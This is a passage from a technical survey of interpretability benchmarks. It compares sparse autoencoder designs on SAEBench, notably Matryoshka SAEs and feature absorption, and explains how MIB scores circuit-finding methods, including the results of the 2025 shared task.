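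All six of these designs ask the dictionary as a whole to reconstruct the activation. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, also ask parts of the dictionary to do it alone. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

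Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is a list of dictionary sizes. The last term is a standard addition that helps prevent dead latents. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to be useful on a wide range of text. The last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can specialise. Computing five reconstructions made training take about 50% longer.

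The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use the BatchTopK rule to choose their active latents, so comparing them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs nearly isolates the effect of the nested loss.

### Reconstruction and the other metrics

At an L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences faded, and only P-annealing and ReLU stayed clearly behind. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction, as researchers mostly did in earlier work, would have had little reason to pick Matryoshka.

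The other metrics gave a different ranking. For SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 40 to 200, Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. However, they describe the sparse probing result as only "near best" in their March 2025 update to the SAEBench announcement. They put the advantage of hierarchical designs on absorption and SCR at 30–40%, and Matryoshka was the only hierarchical design among the seven. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200.

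Bussmann and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 40, their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49, and it needed an average of one latent to represent each first letter, compared with three. At higher L0, the language model's loss was about the same when either design's reconstructions replaced the original activations. Removing most of the absorption is worth losing two percentage points of explained variance, unless someone needs very exact reconstructions.

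These two papers aren't independent evidence. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, and Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's own SAEs as their baselines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found a similar pattern on artificial activations, though Chanin had also worked on SAEBench. Two of the five leads are on SCR and TPP, metrics that Chanin later judged unreliable. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore strongest on absorption, where the gap was very large and the nested loss gives a clear reason to expect one.

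ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered, and every other design beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Surprisingly, the best SAEs on sparse probing with a single latent were ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. A design can therefore be poor at nearly everything else and still contain individual latents that match labelled concepts well. This result is of limited practical use because latents in such dense SAEs tend to be harder for people to interpret, and because sparse probing scores were close together.

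The five remaining designs were often hard to tell apart. Their inventors had mostly been trying to improve reconstruction and succeeded, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the other metrics. For example, Gated SAEs beat P-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but consistently had more absorption, so readers of a paper that reported only one of these metrics would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

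The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They used Gemma-2-2B for their main comparisons because it is closer to the models people want to study, so their main ranking comes largely from one layer of one model. According to the update, the advantages may also shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

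### Wider dictionaries and feature splitting

SAEs with larger dictionaries did better on some SAEBench metrics and worse on others. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption became worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

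Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained separately and which have up to a million latents. On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, wider SAEs reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of SAEBench's own training runs.

The proposed cause is feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks up into several specific ones as the dictionary grows. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger SAE can replace it with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each with a direction that includes the punctuation direction. The larger SAE then reconstructs each mark more accurately with a single active latent, and each latent is easy to describe. But no latent represents punctuation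 as a whole, so a researcher who wants to remove that concept has to find and delete all the specific latents. This would explain how a larger dictionary can raise interpretability scores and lower SCR. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when researchers doubled an SAE's width, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts.

Absorption can be seen as a partial form of splitting, in which the general latent remains but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, trained on a small language model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a latent specific to that name was active instead. Someone examining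 the larger SAE could conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue but kept a general one with no such gaps.

The earlier example of the word "short" shows why nested training helps. Its activation was the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group, so the four smaller dictionaries contain only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is active, it reproduces its own direction and leaves a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed it, it is inactive on this word and the squared error in the smaller dictionaries is 2. Absorption would let an ordinary SAE use one fewer active latent without increasing its reconstruction error, but in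 nested training it makes four of the five terms in the loss worse.

The nested loss does nothing to discourage absorption between two latents in the same group, because each of the five reconstructions includes either both or neither. The groups contain thousands of latents, so many pairs could still be affected. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch, so that no two latents would always be grouped together, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better.

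#### Other explanations for the effect of width

SCR could fall as dictionaries grow because the 20 latents that the metric usually deletes are a much smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by varying the number of deletions. Most designs still did worse at about 65,000 latents than at 16,000, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Each comparison used the same number of deletions at both sizes, and a concept split into four times as many pieces might need four times as many deletions.

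SCR improved with width for ReLU SAEs as well as Matryoshka SAEs, although ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores of all the designs and Matryoshka SAEs the highest. The claim in the SAEBench paper's main text that only Matryoshka SAEs improve on disentanglement is therefore too strong. If feature splitting alone explained the decline in the other designs, ReLU SAEs should have become worse too, since nothing in their training discourages it.

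Some latents in the wide SAEs may also have had too little training, because every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens, whatever its width. At an L0 of 40, that gives 20 billion latent activations, which if spread evenly would be about 5 million for each latent in the smallest SAEs but only about 300,000 in the largest. Karvonen and colleagues found that many metrics reached most of their final score by 50 million tokens, but they based this on SAEs with 16,000 latents and suggest that larger ones might benefit from more. Matryoshka SAEs had the same training data and mostly kept or improved their scores at larger widths, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain everything.

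### The choice of L0

No value of L0 was best on every metric. A higher L0 reduced absorption, as expected, because an SAE that is allowed more active latents benefits less from merging them. Scores on SCR and sparse probing were sometimes best at moderate L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues come closest to recommending a particular SAE in their update, where they suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 in their compromise range of 50 to 150 may do well across many tasks.

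A high L0 may also have drawbacks that none of SAEBench's metrics would detect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rewrote sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, latents that were active only 0.5% to 5% of the time stayed active in 65% of cases when $k$ was 32, but in only 50% when it was 128. Dictionary width mattered much less, with averages for 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents all within about two percentage points of one another. The researchers think that raising $k$ leaves more latents with nearly equal values around the cutoff between those a TopK SAE keeps and those it discards, so a small change of wording can replace one active latent with another.

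This complicates the advice on L0, because raising $k$ to reduce absorption may produce rare latents that depend on how a sentence is worded. These experiments covered only TopK SAEs, so the effect might be smaller in other designs, particularly those with fixed thresholds.

### Later papers that used SAEBench

SAEBench has become a common way to test new SAE methods. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses its sparse probing, absorption and SCR tests. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses several of its metrics to test whether combining eight SAEs works better than using one, and reports that the simplest way of combining them did poorly on SCR and TPP. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses SAEBench's original settings to evaluate an SAE design that allows latents to be negative as well as positive.

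The clearest sign of SAEBench's influence is that some authors have adopted its argument as well as its code. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a new training method and calls reconstruction a proxy that doesn't show whether latents are useful. It uses SCR to test usefulness and reports better scores than a standard baseline at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. But SCR is also a proxy, and it improves on reconstruction only if it is sound. Chanin rejected it in the audit, which appeared in the same month as *Aligned Training*.

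More recent work accounts better for chance differences between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores on RAVEL and the newer 113-task sparse probing test for five SAEs per setting, each trained from a different random start. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs using the same batch size, warm-up periods and 500 million tokens as SAEBench. It adds Qwen3-8B to the two original models, which partly answers the objection that SAEBench used too few models.

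Most of these papers use only some of the eight metrics. This is partly reasonable because some metrics are slow and others don't suit small models. But SAEBench doesn't require any particular set of metrics, so when a paper reports only two metrics and its new method wins on both, readers can't tell whether the authors ran the other six or what they found.

### Adoption of Matryoshka SAEs

Google DeepMind is the most prominent adopter of Matryoshka training. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs combine JumpReLU thresholds with a Matryoshka loss. According to the public announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws discovered in the first Gemma Scope. The team also pointed to evidence that it reduces feature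 absorption.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. They report reconstruction, automated interpretability and how often latents activate, but no SAEBench scores and no comparison with SAEs trained without the nested loss. They also say that researchers have not agreed on any reliable metric for SAE quality. The announcement claims that Matryoshka training fixed flaws in the earlier SAEs, but the technical paper has no measurements that would show this.

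It is hard to say how much SAEBench influenced the decision. The technical paper cites neither SAEBench nor the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, but three of its six authors, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, also worked on SAEBench, so they must have known that Matryoshka SAEs did well there. Nanda had also helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, though, and the team could easily have adopted them without a benchmark. SAEBench probably made the choice easier to justify, but nothing in the two documents shows that it led to the choice.

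Gemma Scope 2 has made Matryoshka SAEs more common in research, since many people use public SAEs instead of training their own. All the figures in the main text of *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in SAEs, are based on Gemma Scope 2. *Mind the Tail* (2026) adopts the method directly, applying Matryoshka training to ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained on an image model, and credits Bussmann and colleagues for the idea. Matryoshka training can be added to these other designs because it changes the loss and can work with any rule for choosing active latents.

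*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing and concept removal, but tries to fix a remaining problem: two training runs may produce different general latents. This makes it harder to treat a latent as a fact about the language model, because a concept that appears in one run but not the next may reflect the SAE more than the model.

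Adoption of nested training has not been universal. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Its overview lists the SAEs by their top-$k$ values, 50 and 100, and does not mention nested training. Both values are within the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommended, but SAE researchers were already using similar values before SAEBench, so the match is weak evidence that SAEBench influenced the choice.

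## How MIB ranks circuit-finding methods

MIB has one leaderboard for methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate a single variable inside an activation. The circuit leaderboard measures how much of a model's preference for the right answer remains when only the circuit is left intact. In the original comparison, the best methods either used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once or trained a mask over all of them. Two teams in a 2025 competition built on these methods and substantially raised one of MIB's two scores, but barely improved the other.

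### Tasks and models

The circuit track has four tasks. One is IOI, the task with Mary, John and the apple. The arithmetic task asks for the sum or difference of two numbers of up to two digits, in six phrasings. The multiple-choice task asks about the colours of objects, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours lettered A to D. The prompt always contains the answer, so a model only needs to find the right option and give its letter. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses the same format for grade-school science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes. MIB separates ARC's easy and challenge questions because models are much less accurate on the challenge questions.

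*MIB* adds the two little-studied multiple-choice tasks to the familiar IOI and arithmetic tasks because methods might otherwise improve only on the few kinds of sentence commonly used to develop them. If a method does well on both IOI and the multiple-choice questions, the progress is more likely to be real. It also helps that the two multiple-choice tasks share a format, because the colour questions test only the handling of lettered options, while ARC also tests knowledge of the world.

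Eleven combinations of model and task remain after the 75% accuracy rule is applied. GPT-2 Small qualifies only for IOI. Llama-3.1 is the only model in the arithmetic task, because Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so their answers often take more than one token. Llama-3.1 gives the right name in only 69% of IOI sentences when its output is unrestricted, but it always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. This comparison between the two names is closer to what the circuit scores measure.

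The official scores come from private test sets. The private IOI set has its own sentence templates, names, places and objects. The private colour set has only 50 questions, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change a score.

### The counterfactual inputs

In the earlier IOI example, the counterfactual made Mary the giver, which reversed the correct answer. The circuit track uses a third person instead: "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". This makes Mary and John equally sensible answers. Activations from this sentence carry the names and the setting, but not the repetition of John's name that lets the model rule him out.

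Mueller and colleagues give an example of why the choice of counterfactual matters. If the counterfactual replaced a name with a random one, the task would become choosing the right person over a random name, and a model might use a different mechanism for that than for choosing between Mary and John.

For arithmetic, the main counterfactual has different numbers, so "The sum of 27 and 64" might be paired with "The sum of 42 and 29". For the multiple-choice tasks, the counterfactuals change features such as the order of the options or the letters that label them. In a question about colour, for example, the correct colour can stay the same while its letter changes from D to C. A circuit found this way covers how the model handles options and letters, but may leave out the parts that recall the facts needed to answer the question.

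### Faithfulness

To test a circuit $C$, MIB patches everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual. It then computes $m$, the model's score (or logit) for the right answer minus its logit for the counterfactual's right answer. The Bob sentence has no particular right answer. Earlier IOI research compared the two names in the original sentence, so for the apple sentence $m$ would be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

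Faithfulness compares this with the full model $N$ and with the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every component has its counterfactual value:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model's preference for "Mary" is 4 and the empty circuit's is 0. A circuit with a preference of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means its preference equals the full model's.

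Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some components push a model towards the wrong answer, and if the circuit leaves them out, patching removes most of their influence. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25. Whether this is a success depends on the circuit's purpose. Such a circuit performs the task better than the model, so it can't completely describe what the model does.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

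Any circuit can become more faithful by growing, since the largest possible circuit is the whole model. MIB therefore needs a measure of size that works for methods that select edges, whole components or parts of components. It uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the components at either end of an edge, $N_u$ is the set of numbers in $u$'s output, which MIB calls neurons, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons that the circuit includes. Suppose an attention head has 1,000 neurons and 200 outgoing edges. Including one of the edges adds 1 to the circuit's size, including the whole head adds 200, and including just one neuron adds 0.2. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the size as a proportion.

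A method that selects a head because one of its connections matters therefore has to count the other 199 toward the circuit's size as well, whereas an edge-based method can leave them out.

### CPR and CMD

Any cut-off for including an edge in a circuit is arbitrary, so MIB tests each method at nine sizes, from 0.1% of the model to 50%, and adds the full model as a tenth point. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and two scores come from it:

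$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Its best value is 0. MIB estimates both with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends.

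Suppose there were only three points, with a faithfulness of 0 for the empty circuit, 1.2 at half size and 1 for the full model. The scores would be

$$\text{CPR} = 0.5 \times \frac{0 + 1.2}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{1.2 + 1}{2} = 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85$$

$$\text{CMD} = 0.5 \times \frac{1 + 0.2}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.2 + 0}{2} = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35$$

If the half-size circuit had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1, CPR would have been 0.75 and CMD 0.25. Outperforming the model therefore improves CPR by 0.1 and worsens CMD by the same amount. For circuits that never outperform the model, the two scores always add up to 1, so they contain the same information.

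Because of this conflict, Mueller and colleagues select edges differently for each score. An edge's importance is positive if it supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest values, which leaves out the harmful ones. For CMD, they ignore the sign and keep the edges with the largest effects. A method's two published scores can therefore come from two different series of circuits.

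A method that found nothing useful would have a faithfulness of about 0 at every circuit size up to 50%, but the curve still has to rise to 1 for the full model. This rise adds 0.25 to CPR, so the worst scores in practice are 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD. MIB's random circuits score very close to these values.

Small circuits also have little effect on the scores, because circuit size is measured on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one. Suppose one method's circuits are useless at 0.5% of the model and perfect from 1% upwards, while another's are useless at 5% and perfect from 10% upwards. The second method needs ten times as many edges, but their CMDs of 0.0075 and 0.075 differ by less than 0.07. Sizes between 20% and 100% of the model make up four-fifths of the range. Someone who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand would care mostly about sizes that hardly affect either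 score.

### How the methods work

#### Patching every edge

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch it alone and record how much $m$ changes, a method called edge activation patching. The result is exact, but each edge needs a separate run of the model, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so edge activation patching has scores only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, the two smallest language models.

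#### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. It uses a gradient, which shows how fast $m$ would change if a given activation changed slightly. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original sentence, $a'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual, and the second factor is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. If $u$'s output is a single number that changes from 3 to 1, and $m$ rises by 0.4 for each unit, the score is 0.8. The researcher needs a run on each sentence and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, and can then score every edge in the model.

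The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, which is often wrong. Suppose $m$ rises by 2 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching would lower $m$ by 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

#### Integrated gradients

EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two sentences. (IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining neural networks.) In the last example, the gradient is 2 from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 3. With enough points the average is 2/3, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the right answer, 2.

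MIB tests two versions of EAP-IG, each with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends the vectors that represent the two sentences' tokens, then runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations instead blends the activations inside the network, separately for each layer, so a 12-layer model needs about 60 runs instead of five.

#### Information flow routes

Information flow routes (IFR) uses no counterfactual. It gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ a high score if $u$'s output makes up much of $v$'s input. If the absolute values in $v$'s input add up to 10, but to only 6 after subtracting $u$'s output from the input, $u$ gets 4 points. IFR then divides these by the total points of all the components that feed into $v$, so that their shares add up to 1. The score doesn't take into account whether any of this information affects the answer.

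Researchers also can't use the shares to rank edges across the whole model, because an edge into a component with few inputs automatically gets a large share. They therefore build IFR circuits by greedy search, starting from the model's output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

#### Learned masks

The methods above score each edge by itself. A mask method instead trains a number for every edge that sets how much of its original value to keep, and the rest comes from the counterfactual. These numbers are trained to keep the model's predictions close to the original while removing as many edges as possible. The edges still open after training form the circuit. MIB's example is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which estimates each edge's probability of belonging to the circuit by leaving some edges fully open during training, closing others and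 setting a random subset to values in between.

UGS partly closes many edges at the same time, so it can detect their combined effects. If two heads do the same job, patching either one changes nothing because the other still does it, so edge activation patching would score both as useless. Closing both at once shows that at least one of them is necessary. However, UGS needs so much memory that it wouldn't run on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte graphics card, even with one example at a time.

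### The original results

*MIB* ran every method on IOI with GPT-2 Small, and on IOI and the colour questions with Qwen-2.5. The table shows the public test scores from the paper's first version. Each cell lists CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better).

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
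| Edge activation patching | 0.02 / 2.28 | 0.49 / 1.19 | 0.56 / 0.92 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 2.01 | 0.03 / 1.91 | 0.14 / 1.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.58 | 0.04 / 0.78 |
| IFR | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.18 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution methods (EAP and its relatives) and mask optimisation did best, and that EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. These methods beat random circuits by so much that the general conclusion is hard to doubt. The order among the top methods is less clear, because EAP-IG-activations matched or beat EAP-IG-inputs on CMD in all three columns, and UGS had the best CPR on the colour questions.

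UGS had a CPR of 0.96 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2, so its circuits reproduced the model closely and rarely outperformed it, which is the aim of its training. EAP-IG-inputs had the same CMD but a CPR of 2.01, so the circuits built for CPR preferred the right name about twice as strongly as the full model, averaged over all circuit sizes. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 behaves could choose either method based on these scores, but UGS needs more memory.

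Edge activation patching did surprisingly poorly, given that it measures exactly what EAP only estimates. It led on GPT-2 but had a CMD of 0.49 on IOI with Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs had 0.03. It also did worse than random edges in a small model whose true circuit was known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. But EAP also treats edges separately, and UGS, which doesn't, wasn't the best overall. The shortage of examples therefore seems the more likely explanation, although nobody has tested it.

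#### Larger models and harder tasks

On arithmetic with Llama-3.1, EAP-IG-inputs had a CMD of 0.00 after rounding, so its circuits matched the model at almost every size. On ARC, its CMD was worse, at 0.11 on the easy questions and 0.22 on the challenge set. Averaging the gradients clearly helped on IOI but not on ARC, where plain EAP scored 0.11 and 0.18. EAP-IG-activations did much worse than both on ARC, with 0.30 and 0.37. A benchmark with only IOI and arithmetic would have made circuit finding look almost solved, so these results justify including little-studied tasks.

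IFR's performance depended heavily on the model. Mueller and colleagues describe it as considerably better than random in most cases, but on Gemma-2 its CMD was never more than 0.03 better than that of random circuits, and on IOI with Llama-3.1 its CMD was worse than random (0.84 versus 0.74). Evidently, a lot of information can flow along routes that don't matter for the answer.

Methods that selected neurons generally did poorly, as expected from how MIB counts circuit size. The colour questions were an exception, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. On these, the integrated-gradients version of neuron selection had a CPR of 2.03 on Gemma-2 and 1.96 on Llama-3.1, compared with 1.55 and 1.09 for EAP-IG-inputs. This may be because a few neurons carry most of what a model needs to pick a letter, so including all of their outgoing edges adds few unnecessary ones.

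#### Counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation

EAP compares each activation with a second value, usually the activation's value on the counterfactual input. Researchers can also use the activation's average over the whole dataset, or an optimal ablation, which is a fixed vector trained to hurt the model's performance as little as possible.

Counterfactual values gave the best circuits overall. For EAP on IOI with GPT-2, CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.28 with averages and 0.29 with optimal ablations. Averages might do worse because the average activation lacks the names and the setting as well as the clue about who is giving, so EAP also assigns importance to edges that carry information both sentences share.

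However, MIB tests every circuit by patching in counterfactual values, which gives an advantage to methods that use the same values to find circuits. Mueller and colleagues say they expected counterfactual values to do better for this reason. The result doesn't show that they would also do better if the test used averages. Even in MIB's test, they didn't always do better. With Qwen-2.5 on IOI, EAP had a CPR of 0.27 with counterfactual values, no better than random, but 0.70 with averages and 0.71 with optimal ablations.

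Mueller and colleagues also simplified the procedure for computing optimal ablations. The full method trains the fixed vectors together with a mask, but they trained the vectors alone to save computing time and then used them in EAP. The full method might therefore score higher.

### The 2025 competition

Three of the four teams in the BlackboxNLP shared task entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track. One team combined existing methods, another changed how edges are selected after scoring, and the third scored whole paths through the network. Arad and colleagues report the results on the hidden test sets.

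#### Combining methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, suspected that different methods favour different components, so combining the methods would partly cancel out their errors. Their parallel ensemble gives each edge the average of its scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. All three estimate the same quantity, so their scores are on a similar scale. The plain average worked better than the weighted averages, maximums and minimums they also tried.

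The sequential ensemble starts a slower method from the scores of a faster one. The team set the initial mask for edge pruning, a mask method like UGS, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, then trained it for 1,000 steps. A trained mask shows only how much an edge matters, not whether it helps or hurts the task. Building circuits for CPR also requires this sign, so the team either reused it from EAP-IG-inputs or calculated whether opening the edge a little further would help.

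The hybrid ensemble averages the four sets of scores from the three EAP variants and the trained mask. The table gives the scores Mondorf and colleagues report for the hidden test sets.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 colours | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
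| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in all three cases. Arad and colleagues compare the hybrid's score of 2.43 on GPT-2 with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, a gain of 0.58. But according to Mondorf and colleagues, EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.85 on the public test set and 1.89 on the hidden set. Compared with 1.89, the gain is 0.54, which is still large.

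The hybrid was less impressive on CMD, where its average matched the baseline's 0.03. It was 0.01 worse on each of the two IOI combinations and 0.01 better on the colour questions. The parallel ensemble's average CPR on the hidden sets was no higher than the baseline's, although the team describes the ensemble as a consistent improvement. A sharp fall on the colour questions cancelled out its gains on IOI.

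The team searched for the edge pruning settings that gave the lowest CMD minus CPR on MIB's validation data. Any competitor would do something similar, and the hidden test set protects against fitting to particular examples, but not against fitting to the scores themselves. CPR varies much more than CMD on these tasks, so the search would mostly have favoured settings that raised CPR, and the gains did appear in CPR.

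#### Choosing edges

Nikankin and colleagues, the second team, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built circuits from them. They had noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and removed edges whose scores had inconsistent signs.

They also filled a fixed share of each circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute score. This gives a range of compromises between MIB's two ways of selecting edges. Finally, they replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which either includes or excludes each edge and searches for the combination with the highest total score within set limits. A greedy search adds one edge at a time and can't undo earlier choices, so it may miss a better combination that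 begins with a weak edge.

The figures Arad and colleagues publish hardly support their description of this team's CMD scores as especially strong. Compared with the EAP-IG-inputs baseline, the method was 0.01 better on three of the nine combinations the team entered, equal on three and 0.01 worse on two. On the ninth, the colour questions with Llama-3.1, it was far worse, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. The first version of the MIB paper also gives 0.14 for the baseline on both test sets, so a mix-up between the sets can't explain this gap.

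Even the small gains are doubtful. For IOI, Arad and colleagues give EAP-IG-inputs a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.02 on Qwen-2.5, the figures Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set. For the hidden set they list 0.02 and 0.01, the same as the new method's scores.

The method did better on CPR, beating the published baseline on seven of the nine combinations. On IOI with Llama-3.1, it raised the score from 2.08 to 2.39. It also raised CPR from 1.05 to 1.22 on the Llama-3.1 colour questions, where its CMD was very poor. Circuits that strongly outperformed the model would produce this pattern. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model, but the colour-question result is a clear exception.

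#### Scoring paths

Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from the model's input to its output. An edge may belong to many paths, some that help with a task and some that don't, and an edge score combines their effects. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, changes only what travels along one path, by removing its effect or replacing it with the counterfactual one. Ordinary patching methods would also disturb other paths that share an edge with that path.

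On IOI with GPT-2, the method had a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, among the best results on both scores. On the same task with Qwen-2.5, its CPR was 0.35 and its CMD was 0.57, not far from those of random circuits. Edge activation patching also did very well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen-2.5. GPT-2 Small and IOI have been the standard test case for years, and these two results show that relying on it alone can be misleading.

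#### Missing scores and computing costs

The competition required only the three combinations in the table of ensemble results, and two of the three teams entered no others. The ensembles therefore have no scores on Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, arithmetic or ARC. The edge-selection method has scores on nine of the eleven combinations, all except ARC on Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues warn against concluding that the missing runs would have required too much computation, since the teams may have lacked memory or access to graphics cards before the deadline.

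Nobody measured how much computation each entry used. The hybrid ensemble runs three attribution methods and trains a mask, so it must use more than any of them alone. EAP-IG-inputs needs only a handful of runs per example. A researcher working on a small model might accept the extra computation to get a better circuit, but for a large model EAP-IG-inputs could be the only realistic choice. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much accuracy the extra computation adds.

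Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. On the three required combinations, the hybrid ensemble had the best average CPR of the entries. On CMD, the leading methods were often tied to two decimal places.

### Methods from 2026

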